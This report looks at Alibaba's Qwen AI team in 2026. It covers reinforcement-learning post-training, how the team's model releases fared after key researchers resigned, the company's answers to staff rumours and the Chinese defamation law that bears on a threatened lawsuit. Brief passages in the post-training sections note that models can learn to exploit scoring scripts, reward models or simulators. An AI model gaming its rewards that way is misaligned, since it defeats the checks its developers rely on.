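Yu Bowen was one of the two corresponding authors on the GSPO paper. Because the method was published, his successor could read it, as could anyone at a rival company. Part of what a post-training leader knows therefore remains available after that person leaves. The paper is less helpful for unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed and which scoring rules the models learned to exploit.

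### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

Yang and colleagues ended their 2025 report with a plan to devote more computing power to reinforcement learning, especially for agents, models that act through software tools and learn from the results. Qwen's 2026 publications show the team doing this.

*SWE-Universe* (February 2026) describes how Qwen researchers turned real software tasks into practice environments on a very large scale. The model could take up to 200 turns on a task, with actions such as reading files, editing code and running it. A script then marked the result as pass or fail. As with the mathematics problems, the researchers first removed tasks that were too easy or too hard. Training raised a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model's score from about 32% to 42% on a test of software repairs in several programming languages. The team also applied the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking,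 then its flagship.

A long task makes the scoring problem harder, because if the model fails after 150 turns, a single zero doesn't show which turn was the mistake. Zheng and colleagues had anticipated this with a version of GSPO that can give different parts of an answer different advantages, though someone still has to decide how to set them. Long tasks also vary a lot in length, so chips can stand idle while the slowest task finishes. SWE-Universe used a training system in which tasks don't wait for one another, and reported that it ran two to four times as fast as existing systems.

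By June the team was also simulating environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduced a language model that predicts how a computer system would respond to an agent's actions. It covers seven kinds of environment, including web browsing, the command line and Android phones. The researchers used it to imitate 4,000 environments from OpenClaw, an agent framework, and trained other models in the simulations. Those models improved on two tests of agent work, one of them Qwen's own. Simulated practice should be easier to expand than training on real systems, but an agent may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

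Alibaba described the training of its August flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, in more general terms, attributing improvements to "jointly scaling reinforcement learning environments and compute". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the Qwen team attributed the model's ability to keep working on long tasks to a major expansion of its training environments. Neither explanation shows whether the team still uses the four stages of 2025 in their original order, or which algorithm it now uses.

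### The decisions that fall to the person in charge

Alibaba has not published a description of Zhou Hao's duties, but the technical reports show what someone in his position has to decide, or at least propose to others.

Much of the work is choosing data. Four thousand well-chosen problems were enough for a large improvement in 2025, and the choice of practice environments matters similarly for agents. Somebody also has to define success. A script that runs tests will reward any code that passes, even if it passes by a trick, and a reward model trained on people's preferences may give high scores to answers that merely sound good. These flaws can carry over into the finished model, so the design of the scoring affects its safety and honesty as well as its capability.

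The head of post-training also has to choose the order of the stages. The Qwen3 team trained for reasoning before general tasks, and the model lost some mathematical skill in the last stage. Another leader might have stopped earlier, mixed mathematics into the last stage, or released separate models for different purposes. All of this work draws on the same limited supply of chips. The distillation result suggests that a team short of computing power should concentrate reinforcement learning on its largest models and train the small ones to imitate them. But the head of post-training probably has to argue for a computing budget rather than set it, because Alibaba now coordinates computing power across the group.

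Finally, someone has to decide when to stop training. Scores may still be rising on one test while falling on another, and a competitor may be about to release something better. The head of post-training presumably shares that decision with Liu Dayiheng, who leads Qwen, and with executives who have products to launch.

A new head can take over this work quickly if the previous one left good records and an experienced team. Otherwise, the team may spend months repeating old mistakes. It is therefore reasonable to expect a loss like Yu Bowen's to set the team back, though that depends heavily on who else leaves.

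### The investor's estimate

The forecast of a delay came from one investor, whom 36Kr did not name. In Cheng's English version, the investor said that if "this group really leaves", Qwen could lose "at least six months to a year" while Alibaba rebuilt and retrained the team. The group was Lin Junyang, Yu Bowen and the others who resigned with them, so the estimate is for losing all of them, not a head of post-training alone.

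The worry had a reasonable basis. Qwen's core team was only about a twentieth the size of ByteDance's Seed, so each departure removed a larger share of its experience. Even with the other Tongyi Lab teams, Alibaba had only a few hundred people working on such models. Several younger researchers reportedly resigned on the same day as Lin Junyang, though it is still not publicly known how many left. But the investor gave no calculation, spoke before anyone knew who would leave, and may have had money in Alibaba or a competitor.

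Measuring a delay directly would require knowing when Qwen would otherwise have released its models, so the best substitutes are the pace of its releases and the gap between its models and its rivals'.

### What Qwen released afterwards

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists four generations of Qwen between February and August 2026, from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8. Only Qwen3.5 clearly came out before the resignations. Its first model appeared on 17 February, and Willison thought the Qwen3.5 family was exceptionally good, despite the complaints LatePost heard inside Alibaba.

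The most useful source of independent scores is Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models and combines the results into an index.

| Date in 2026 | Qwen model | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January, before the resignations | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 40 on the index; Kimi K2.5 had 47, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had 42 |
| February to May | Qwen3.5, then Qwen3.6 | Several models of different sizes |
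| 20 May | Qwen3.7-Max | Seventh on the index |
| August | Qwen3.8-Max | 56 on the index; Kimi K3 had 57, GLM-5.2 had 51 |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | First on 4 of the 16 tests that Alibaba published |

The January scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which placed Qwen's flagship seven points behind the best Chinese model in its comparison, Kimi K2.5 from the start-up Moonshot. The August scores come from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. By then Qwen was one point behind Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, and had overtaken GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ranked Qwen fifth in the world. Its scores of 58 for Qwen and 60 for Kimi K3 differ from The Decoder's, probably because it used a different version of the index.

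Models' scores are comparable only within a row of the table, because Artificial Analysis revises the index. It later listed the September version of the August flagship, *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, with a score of just 34. The model is unlikely to have become that much worse within weeks, so the index has evidently become harder.

Alibaba announced Qwen3.7-Max in a press release on 20 May 2026, eleven weeks after Lin Junyang resigned. It said the model could work on a task for up to 35 hours and use tools more than 1,000 times without getting worse. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also from the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, placed the model in the top rank of Chinese models. So a new flagship appeared well within the time when the investor expected the team to be rebuilding.

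Qwen3.8-Max is the better test of post-training, because Alibaba attributed its gains partly to reinforcement learning. It scored ten points higher than its predecessor from about three months earlier. On GDPval-AA, which compares models on professional tasks, it scored 1,739, behind only Claude Opus 5 and ahead of Kimi K3 at 1,685. But it took 64 steps per task, against 14 for Qwen3.7-Max, and had to read fifteen times as much text. A model can do well on agent tests by taking many steps, but customers have to pay for them. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher on the main index and cost a quarter less to run.

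The team also remained strong in small models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that this open model, with 27 billion weights, scored within a point of a GLM model with 753 billion and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. Given the model's size, Alibaba may well have distilled it from a larger one, but the company has not published its training method.

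### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November, five days before the general release, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

Qwen4-Max's most obvious advances were in its design, which Alibaba settles before post-training begins. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a main network of 2.4 trillion weights, of which the model uses 71 billion at a time. Qwen3.8-Max's main network was the same size, but it used 95 billion. The new model also skips parts of a long prompt that it doesn't need and has extra connections between layers that make training more reliable.

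On Alibaba's own test of office work, Qwen4-Max scored higher than Qwen3.8-Max and used up to 35% fewer tokens. On a set of command-line tasks, it used up to 49% fewer. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary of the Qwen team's announcement on a Korean developers' forum, put the cost of an office task at $1.67, down from $4.43. This addressed the main weakness of the August model. The drop in tokens may reflect better post-training, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to work more directly, but part of the lower cost came from a 25% cut in the input price. Alibaba has not said how much of the lower cost came from each.

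Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 tests in Alibaba's own announcement, according to the Korean summary. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12. Launch coverage implied a more favourable comparison. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported Alibaba's statement that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests. Companies choose which tests to publish, so the 16 results are unlikely to understate the model's performance. They suggest that Qwen was still among the leading developers in November but not ahead of them.

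Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, though it plans to release smaller Qwen4 models openly. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasted this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with open weights. The decision is therefore weak evidence that the departure of Lin Junyang, who had championed open models, changed Alibaba's policy.

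### Why the record can't settle the question

The releases are strong evidence against the simplest version of the prediction, that Qwen would make no progress for half a year or more, but much weaker evidence that the departures did no harm.

Some of the later success came from work that began before the resignations. Qwen3.8-Max used an enlarged version of the Qwen3.5 design, which the team had already finished by then. The SWE-Universe training environments also date from before March. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen et al., 2026) lists Lin Junyang and Hui Binyuan among the core contributors to a coding model that the team described in March. Any damage from the departures would probably appear later, in models that the old team had not begun. Qwen4-Max is the most likely such model so far, but outsiders don't know when work on it started.

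Most of the team also seems to have stayed, including Liu Dayiheng, so the investor's condition was only partly met. Management may have made up for some of the losses with the extra resources it promised in March. Alibaba was expanding its computing capacity. It said in a May press release that more than 560,000 of its Zhenwu AI chips had been delivered, but it didn't say how many of these Qwen's researchers could use. If Qwen received far more computing power after the resignations, its models could have improved even if the team had become less effective.

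Zhou Hao's contribution is equally hard to isolate. At Google he worked on reinforcement learning over many steps, where Qwen had improved most visibly by August. But the team had announced that direction in May 2025, eight months before Alibaba hired him, and it is unclear when he took charge. Liu Dayiheng may have overseen much of the work on Qwen3.7-Max.

The published scores are compatible with a smaller delay, of a month or two, and with no delay at all. Without the resignations, Qwen3.8-Max might have come out in June, used half as many steps, or overtaken Kimi K3.

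## How have earlier rumours and denials about Alibaba's AI staff turned out?

Alibaba publicly denied at least three other stories about its AI staff in 2026 before the one about Zhou Hao, and nobody has shown any of those denials to be false. That is limited evidence of their accuracy, because only the June denial, about chief scientist Zhou Jingren, was specific enough for later events to test it properly, and it held up. The March denial was probably true if read narrowly, and the September denial left part of the rumour unanswered.

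The last column of the table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Claim | Who made it | Alibaba's answer | What is known now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Qwen's core team had resigned together, and Alibaba was retreating from open models | Posts online | Denied both on 5 March | Several leaders had left, but most of the team seems to have stayed; Alibaba still releases open models, though its newest flagship is closed |
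| 12 June | Zhou Jingren had handed in his resignation | Posts online, then news sites | Denied on 14 June | He appeared in public as chief scientist on 10 September |
| 9 September | The former DingTalk head Wuzhao was back, in the Qwen Office division | Unnamed media | Denied the same day | No later report of a return |
| 25 November | Qwen-VL head Bai Shuai was on long leave and about to go | DoNews, from unnamed sources | No published answer | No later report on him |
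| 26 November | Speech head Xu Jin was about to go | DoNews, from unnamed sources | Unclear | No later report on him |
| 27 November | Zhou Hao had left | A self-media account | Denied the same day, with a promise to sue | No independent confirmation either way |

### March: "no mass resignation"

After Lin Junyang announced his exit, people online claimed that the whole core team had left with him. Cheng reported in China Daily that Alibaba denied this on 5 March. The company said the Qwen team remained stable, there had been no mass resignation and all products were running normally. It also denied that it was scaling back its open-source strategy, changing the direction of the models or setting commercial targets tied to user numbers.

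The denial of a mass resignation is hard to disprove because nobody has defined how many departures would count as one. 连线Insight's *阿里还需要周靖人吗？* (2026), a column on DoNews, claimed that the team had lost nearly half its strength overnight. The core team had slightly more than 100 people, so that would mean about fifty departures, and no outlet has documented close to that many. The column also gives inconsistent dates for Lin Junyang's departure, April in one paragraph and March in another. Alibaba was probably right that the team had not left en masse, but "stable" overstated the condition of a team that had just lost its technical lead and its head of post-training.

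Since promising to "adhere to its open-source strategy", Alibaba has released open weights for its August flagship but not for Qwen4-Max. *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗*, a commentary published on TMTPost (钛媒体) in June by a contributor called AI唱反调, pointed out that Qwen3.5-Omni was already closed. None of this clearly broke the promise, because Alibaba had never opened every model and could open far fewer without clearly abandoning the strategy.

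The worry about commercial targets also had some basis. In September, 正见TrueView argued that Alibaba had begun to judge its AI work by how many tokens it sold rather than by test scores, based largely on the name Token Foundry and the pattern of reorganisations. This doesn't contradict the March denial, because tokens sold are a different measure from user numbers, but it does suggest that the people spreading the rumour had noticed a real change of emphasis.

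### June: the chief scientist who stayed

The rumour about Zhou Jingren is the best documented of the group, because one outlet described how it received the story. Alibaba named him chief scientist on 8 June. According to 鞭牛士, a technology news outlet, someone who claimed inside knowledge contacted it on 9 and 10 June to say that Zhou Jingren was leaving. The outlet held the story back. His departure was the only part of the tip that Alibaba had not just announced.

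The claim that Zhou Jingren was leaving Alibaba began to spread quickly online at about 11 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The next morning, 鞭牛士 published an article saying that a partner of the company who had just become chief scientist was unlikely to leave so soon. But Alibaba had replaced another senior manager within days that same week, and several sources now seemed to agree. DoNews followed at 09:19, crediting an account called 智能纪元AGI with the claim that Zhou had submitted his resignation and that the company was processing it. TMTPost also carried the claim that day, attributing it only to "related reports" and noting that Alibaba had not responded. The claim had reached established news sites in under a day without anyone naming the person it came from.

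The apparent agreement between sources was weak evidence, because they could all have read the same post or heard the same tip.

Yicai published Alibaba's reply at 14:26 on Sunday 14 June, about 39 hours after the rumour began to spread widely. Alibaba called the resignation "pure rumour", said people had been organising its spread online over the previous few days, and asked the public not to pass on untrue information.

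Some commentators read a lot into the delay. 连线Insight found it intriguing, and AI唱反调 wrote that such a silence usually means something is being worked out behind the scenes. AI唱反调 considered the story partly true and thought Alibaba had probably needed an agreed public position while internal negotiations continued. It offers no source for this, and it overlooks that the 39 hours ran from late on a Friday night to a Sunday afternoon, when a press office may be slow.

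News outlets quoted Alibaba's denial differently, so its exact wording isn't certain. Yicai and Southern Metropolis Daily both quoted the company as denying that Zhou Jingren had resigned (辞职, *cizhi*). National Business Daily's version used 离职 (*lizhi*, to leave a job), as did the November denial. Someone working out his notice has resigned but not yet left, so only the first version directly contradicts the claim that a resignation was being processed. Alibaba's press office may have sent reporters slightly different texts, or a reporter may have changed the word without thinking it mattered.

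Later events support the denial. Zhou Jingren appeared as Alibaba's chief scientist on a panel at a Shanghai technology conference on 10 September, his latest known public appearance, alongside the chief executive of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. A resignation in process on 12 June would normally have taken effect well before then. He could have resigned before the company persuaded him to stay, but almost anything he did next would fit that theory, so it is useless as an explanation without evidence.

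He was missing later that month from Alibaba's cloud conference, where he had presented seven new models a year earlier. 正见TrueView could not find him in the guest list on the conference website, and took this as a sign that he had lost influence, not that he had left. The rumour that he had left was wrong, but he had lost day-to-day control of the models four days before it spread, so it was natural to guess that he would soon leave.

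Alibaba published no evidence for its claim of an organised campaign. The repeated tips to 鞭牛士 show that at least one person was pushing the story before it became public. The tips are equally consistent with a campaign and with one talkative employee who believed the story.

### September: a narrow denial

Chen Hang, known at Alibaba as Wuzhao (无招), founded the company's workplace app DingTalk. He lost his job as its chief executive on 11 June, the day before the rumour about Zhou Jingren began to spread widely. The Business Times' *Alibaba’s DingTalk chief departs after debate erupts over AI strategy* (2026) named Chen Yusen as his replacement. According to 鞭牛士, a former product manager had posted a 75,000-character resignation essay on Alibaba's internal network, describing midnight checks on staff and managers who watched when a rival's office lights went out. A committee of Alibaba's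 partners then publicly criticised DingTalk's management, and Alibaba replaced Chen Hang a day later.

On 9 September, unnamed media reported that Wuzhao was back at Alibaba, in the division for Qwen Office, an AI assistant for office work. They said his rank and pay were unchanged and his duties were still under discussion. At 18:55 that day, National Business Daily published Alibaba's response that the report was untrue and that Wuzhao "had not returned to the Qwen Office division".

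The rumour was that he had returned to Alibaba and was in a particular division. "Untrue" could apply to the whole story, but the only detail Alibaba gave was about the division. Yicai added that DingTalk and Qwen Office are now in the same division, so the denial also rules out a return to his old product. It doesn't clearly rule out an advisory role or a job elsewhere in the group. Yicai nevertheless reported in its headline that Alibaba had refuted his "return", without mentioning the division. Anyone who read only the headline would have thought Alibaba had denied more than it clearly had.

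### November: three reports in three days

The article about Zhou Hao was the third claim in three days that a senior member of the Qwen team had left or was leaving.

On 25 November, 杨 (2026), in *消息称阿里千问Qwen-VL负责人白帅即将离职*, reported for DoNews that Bai Shuai, who leads the Qwen-VL models for interpreting images and video, was about to leave. The report cited people familiar with the matter as saying that he had already begun a long period of leave and that his next step could not be confirmed. It added that Song Jun, who led similar work at Future Life Lab, another part of Token Foundry, had recently left. Accounts conflict on whether Song is starting a company or joining a firm connected with Alibaba.

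The next day, *阿里千问语音Omni负责人徐进即将离职* (李, 2026) reported that Xu Jin was also about to leave. Xu runs Qwen's speech work and the Qwen-Omni models, which handle sound and video as well as text. DoNews again cited unnamed sources, and this time gave no details about any leave of absence or next job.

The item on Bai Shuai looks more careful than what is known of the Zhou Hao article. Its headline marks the news as unconfirmed, it describes an intermediate state that someone making up a story would have less reason to think of, and it notes what its sources didn't know. But it still comes from a single outlet citing anonymous sources. Its reporter, Yang Liang, also has a mixed record on Alibaba personnel, having written DoNews's June item about Zhou Jingren's supposed resignation and its correct September report that Liu Dayiheng would lead Qwen. Both times DoNews was relaying other people's reporting,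 so those items are little evidence of how good its own sources are.

Alibaba has not publicly responded to the report on Bai Shuai, and no outlet has since reported that he has left, returned to work or joined another company. The Qwen team's statement of 27 November, as reproduced by 东方财富网, complained about a run of untrue stories but did not name Bai or Xu. Readers could easily take the complaint to include the reports about them. If both reports were false, the team could easily have added the two names. The omission makes it somewhat more likely that the reports were at least partly true, although the team may only have wanted to focus on an account it planned to sue.

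### From an appeal to a lawsuit

Alibaba's tone hardened over the year. In March it offered reassurance, and in June it complained about unnamed organisers and appealed to the public. In September it only issued a correction. It did not announce a lawsuit until November.

Alibaba could have threatened one in June. DoNews had named the account behind the resignation claim, Zhou Jingren was far better known than Zhou Hao, and several news sites had carried the story before Alibaba replied. If the company believed somebody was organising the campaign, it also had a stronger grievance than in November. But the November article was a simpler target because it came from one account and contained an error anyone could check. The team may also have lost patience after two other stories in the same week.

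The November reply also came sooner than the June one, but this means little, because the later story broke on a working Friday.

### What is a denial worth?

When a rumour about a departure is true, a company can say nothing, decline to comment on individuals, or confirm the news instead of lying. An explicit denial is therefore some evidence against the rumour, because companies have less reason to issue one when the story is true.

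Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there are 200 rumours that someone has left a company, half of them true. The company flatly denies 5% of the true rumours and 60% of the false ones, and ignores the rest. It therefore issues 5 false denials and 60 true ones. The chance that someone has left despite the company's denial is 5 ÷ 65, or about 8%, compared with 50% before the company responded.

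The answer depends on how often Alibaba denies true stories, which is unknown. If it did so 20% of the time instead of 5%, the chance would be 25%. Alibaba is not known to have denied any departure in 2026 that had happened, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lin Junyang announced his own resignation on X and left the company nothing to deny.

With the same invented numbers, the company would ignore 95 true rumours and 40 false ones, so a rumour it ignored would have about a 70% chance of being true. The report about Bai Shuai is roughly in this position. Silence should make it more believable, but a denial would have counted against it much more strongly, because companies ignore many false rumours too.

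The calculation applies only to the exact claim that the company denied, and the claims in the table vary a lot. A claim that someone has left can be checked for a given day, but a claim that someone is about to leave can't be checked until the person goes or has stayed for a long time. A company could truthfully have said that Bai Shuai was still an employee while he was on his final leave. If Zhou Hao left later, many people would remember the November article as having been right, even if Alibaba's denial was honest when it was made.

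### Why the stories find readers

Rumours about Alibaba's AI staff attract attention partly because so many people really have left. 连线Insight reported that Alibaba's research academy, founded in 2017, had recruited thirteen star scientists within two years. By June 2026 most had left or faded from view, and the column counted only Zhou Jingren and Li Feifei (a database specialist, not the Stanford researcher with the same romanised name) as still in central roles. Lin Junyang has since founded a start-up called Pragmatik Labs, according to 正见TrueView. In August, China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026) reported on a company founded by a former Qwen engineer, possibly the same one.

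The reorganisations made it harder for outsiders to know who was in charge of what. 正见TrueView described another in August, when Alibaba grouped its model laboratory with the consumer Qwen business and Qwen Office. Each change gave some managers smaller jobs, which is a common reason to resign. When a rumour follows a few days later, readers already have a motive in mind and may not ask for a source. 连线Insight gave this explanation for why people believed Zhou Jingren had resigned, a rumour that followed three changes to his role in three months.

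Recruitment by rivals is another ready explanation for departures. Zhou Chang, a former technical head of Qwen, left Alibaba in July 2024 and joined ByteDance, where he led work on images and video for its Doubao models. A machine-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) states that Alibaba then began arbitration against him over a non-compete agreement. Under Chinese labour law, such an agreement can bar a departing employee from working for competitors for up to two years, and the old employer must pay compensation during that period. AI唱反调 repeated, as hearsay, that Zhou Chang had left partly because he struggled to get computing power, and that ByteDance paid the non-compete damages. There is no published outcome to check either claim against.

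Non-compete agreements probably also encourage rumours by delaying announcements. Someone moving to a rival has good reason to keep quiet until the agreement expires or the new employer's lawyers are ready, and the old employer may not want to advertise the loss. For weeks or months, the only people talking may be colleagues who refuse to be named. Reporters then have to choose between an anonymously sourced story and no story, and readers can't easily tell whether the source is a well-informed colleague or someone who made it up.

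Alibaba's rivals have also lost AI staff. Citing other media, Zimubang reported on 6 November that Zhou Chang had now left ByteDance too, to found a company working on AI for the physical world, and that Pang Tianyu had left Tencent after less than nine months. It attributed the departures to large companies moving computing power and money towards agents and away from image and video generation, which is expensive and hard to score.

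That could help explain the reports about Bai Shuai, Song Jun and Xu Jin, since all three work with images, video or sound. It fits Bai and Song less well, because they specialise in models that interpret images rather than generate them. It would be a poor explanation for a departure by Zhou Hao, because money was going into his area, post-training for agents. That gave him less reason to feel neglected but also made him more attractive to other employers.

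## What would Alibaba have to prove in a Chinese court?

To win a case over the article, Alibaba would have to prove that the story of Zhou Hao's departure was false, that the account was at fault in publishing it, and that it damaged the company's reputation. If the denial was accurate, Alibaba should be able to prove falsity easily and fault fairly easily. Damage to reputation would be much harder to prove, because changing jobs is common and not disgraceful.

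### Two possible claims

Article 1024 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) gives companies as well as people a right of reputation, and forbids anyone to violate it by insult, defamation or similar means. It defines reputation as the public's assessment of a person's or company's moral character, prestige, talent and credit.

Chambers' *Defamation & Reputation Management 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose China chapter comes from lawyers at the firm Dacheng, sets out what a claimant has to show:

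- The defendant made a false statement of fact, or an abusive insult, and other people saw it.
- A reasonable reader could tell whom it was about.
- It lowered the claimant's standing, or was likely to.
- The defendant acted intentionally or negligently, and this conduct caused the damage.

The claimant has to establish these points to a standard of "high probability", which is lower than the standard in a criminal trial.

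Alibaba could instead sue for commercial disparagement under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised the law in June 2025, and the new version, which took effect on 15 October 2025, would govern an article from November 2026. Article 12 of the *Anti-Unfair Competition Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) bars a business from making up or spreading false or misleading information that harms another business's commercial reputation or the reputation of its goods, or from getting someone else to do so.

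The revision made this claim easier to bring against a publisher. The old rule, Article 11, protected only a business's competitors, but the rule now protects "other businesses", as the side-by-side texts in *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) show. The February 2026 Chambers guide still cites Article 11 and describes the old, narrower rule.

### Does a self-media account count as a business?

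The disparagement rule applies only to businesses, which Article 2 defines as people, companies and other organisations that make or trade in goods or provide services. A hobbyist who writes about AI would fall outside this definition, but someone who sells advertising, takes paid commissions or steers readers towards products would probably be covered.

*“玩梗”“整活”不是挡箭牌，博主贬损商品被判赔25万元* (*People's Daily*, 3 December 2026) describes a case in which a court applied this distinction. In March 2026 a blogger with more than a million followers posted a video in which a badminton racket burst when it hit a new kind of artificial shuttlecock. He had cut the strings beforehand. When the manufacturer sued, he argued that he was neither its competitor nor a business. The court disagreed, because he ran the account to attract traffic, promote products and earn money from them.

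An earlier case against the car blogger 电车小飞 ("Electric Car Xiaofei") had the same outcome. The court treated him as a business because he drove sales and promoted rival products, according to DoNews' *汽车博主‘电车小飞’因诋毁车企被判赔10万元* (2026), a machine-written news brief.

Before the revision, Chinese courts and scholars were divided over whether disparagement required a competitive relationship and how it differed from harm to reputation, as Liu (2025) reported in *中国における「商業信用毀損」行為の司法認定*, an article in a Japanese intellectual property journal. The new wording should settle much of the first dispute in claimants' favour. Alibaba would therefore not have to argue that a news account competes with an AI developer, though it would still have to show that the account was commercial. No outlet has reported whether or how the account that named Zhou Hao makes money.

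### Was the story false?

If Zhou Hao was still working at Alibaba as usual on 27 November, the easiest point to prove would be that the claim he had left was false. The company could produce his employment contract and payroll records, or he could testify.

The account's best defence would be that the story was true. According to the Chambers guide, substantial truth is enough, so small errors would not defeat it. Chinese verbs have no tense, and the headline's 离职 could describe someone who has left or someone who is leaving. If Zhou Hao was working out his notice, a judge might well find the headline substantially true. Suing would therefore be risky for Alibaba unless Zhou Hao was staying.

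A publisher can lose a disparagement case even if its facts are accurate, because the law also covers misleading information. Times Weekly's *最高法披露江小白诉东方甄选案结果* (2026) summarises an example that the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, publicised in August 2026. A livestream host for the retailer East Buy had said that some packaging of the liquor brand Jiangxiaobai lacked the word *baijiu* (grain spirit). The court found that the host had falsely linked the missing word to the drink's quality and had not mentioned that several of the company's spirits held the relevant certification. East Buy had to pay 300,000 yuan. An article could similarly mislead readers by presenting a real but routine change in Zhou Hao's duties as a departure.

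### Did the account take enough care?

Under the general tort rule in Article 1165 of the *Civil Code of China* (National People's Congress, 2020), a publisher is liable only if it was at fault. Negligence counts as fault, so Alibaba would not have to prove its public accusation that the account invented the story.

News reporting has extra protection. Under Article 1025, people who report news or scrutinise the conduct of others in the public interest are not liable for harming someone's reputation unless they did at least one of the following:

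- made up or distorted the facts
- failed to make reasonable checks on seriously inaccurate information from someone else
- used insulting language.

The article does not require a news licence, so a self-media account could try to rely on it. The account would have to convince the court that it published in the public interest and not just to attract clicks. That argument would not be absurd, because a change in the leadership of a widely used family of AI models is a reasonable subject for news.

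According to the Chambers guide, a defendant who relies on this protection has to prove that it made reasonable checks. Article 1026 lists six factors for judging them. What is publicly known about the account's conduct is thin, but the factors would apply roughly as follows:

- **The credibility of the source.** A close colleague of Zhou Hao would count for much more than an anonymous post in a chat group.
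- **Whether the publisher fully investigated clearly controversial information.** A second source or a question to Alibaba would help the account.
- **Timeliness.** News loses value quickly, which excuses some haste, but readers would have lost little by waiting a day for this story.
- **The connection with public order and good morals.** It is slight.
- **The likelihood of damage to the victim's reputation.** This is lower for a job change than for an allegation of fraud, so the account could argue that it needed to check less.
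- **The publisher's ability to check, and the cost.** Contacting Alibaba's press office is cheap, although the office may not reply.

Alibaba could cite the wrong character in Zhou Hao's name as a sign of carelessness. The account's operator would then have to explain what they did check. If their source was an Alibaba employee who had spoken in confidence, they might have to choose between exposing that person and losing the case.

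Courts have expected even individual bloggers to check what they publish. A blogger named Duan blamed a rash on red underwear from a shop run by the retailer Pangdonglai. According to an account from the Henan High Court, relayed in Huanqiu's *胖东来“红内裤案”办理详情首次披露* (2026), Duan posted the claim without verifying what caused the rash. Three testing laboratories later found that the underwear met the standards for allergenic dyes and colour fastness.

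### Is it defamatory to say that someone changed jobs?

A report that someone has left a company usually doesn't harm their reputation. Zhou Hao's reputation is what people think of his character, prestige, talent and credit, and moving to another employer need not lower any of these. In a field where companies compete for researchers, it may even suggest that he is in demand.

The answer could be different if the article gave a damaging reason for Zhou's departure. A false claim that Alibaba had dismissed him for poor work, or that he had taken trade secrets with him, would attack his talent or character. There is no evidence that the article made such a claim.

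Alibaba has a better argument on its own behalf. Losing a second head of post-training within nine months would suggest that the company cannot keep its senior people and that its models may suffer. A judge could decide that this suggestion damages the company's credit or Qwen's reputation as a product.

One of the six cases on company reputation that the Supreme People's Court published in February 2025 is a partial precedent. Xinhua (新华社, 2025) reported that a media company, wanting to create a talking point, had published false information about a drinks company's business condition without properly investigating it. The court held the media company liable. This is the closest known parallel because the false report concerned the state of a company, not the quality of a product. However, a report that a business is in trouble is more serious than a report that one manager has left.

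Qwen's strong releases since the March resignations would also make Alibaba's argument harder to make. The defence could ask why a false report of one more departure would damage Qwen's standing when the real ones did so little visible harm. Alibaba could reply that a series of such stories gives the impression of a team falling apart, but the account is responsible only for its own article.

A judge could therefore find the story false and careless and still dismiss the claim. Article 1028 entitles people and companies to demand that a news outlet promptly correct or delete inaccurate content, but it also requires that the inaccuracy harmed their reputation.

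### Who could sue?

Alibaba could sue over harm to its own reputation but not over harm to Zhou Hao's. A claimant in a civil case must have a direct interest in it, and under Article 992 nobody can transfer personality rights, which include the right to reputation. If the article insulted Zhou but did not harm the company, only he could sue.

Zhou Hao could also claim for mental distress if it was serious. Article 1183 allows only individuals to make this claim. According to the Chambers guide, awards normally range from 2,000 to 50,000 yuan but can go higher. He probably could not sue for commercial disparagement, because he appears in the story as an employee, not as a business.

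The wrong character would be a poor defence against either claimant. The test is whether a reasonable reader could infer who was meant, and the headline described its subject as Qwen's head of post-training, a job only one person held. Readers who knew the team would have recognised him, and others could have looked him up. The error matters even less to a claim by Alibaba, because the headline named Qwen correctly.

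The likely defendant is the account's operator, who should be traceable because accounts on Chinese platforms have registered owners. An agency may also manage the account, since many Chinese bloggers work with multi-channel networks (MCNs), companies that manage groups of accounts and sell advertising on them. In September 2025 the carmaker Li Auto announced that it had won a final judgment against both a blogger and his MCN, according to Deep News' *Li Auto Announces Results of Network Infringement Case Involving "A5W工" Account Holder* (2025). The blogger had attacked Li Auto's MEGA model the day before its launch.

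Alibaba could probably sue in Hangzhou, where it has its headquarters, even if the account's operator lived elsewhere in China. In cases about online publication, the claimant's home counts as a place where the harm occurred.

### How could anyone measure the loss?

Alibaba denied the story on the day it appeared, which probably limited any damage. The company would have to show that the article caused a loss, such as customers cancelling contracts or researchers turning down job offers. It would then have to separate the article's effect from the effects of two other reports that week about Qwen managers leaving and of the real departures earlier in the year. The denial also spread the rumour, which makes the loss harder to calculate.

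Article 1182 of the Civil Code addresses this problem. It bases compensation on the victim's loss or the wrongdoer's profit. If both are hard to determine and the parties cannot agree, the court sets a sum that fits the circumstances.

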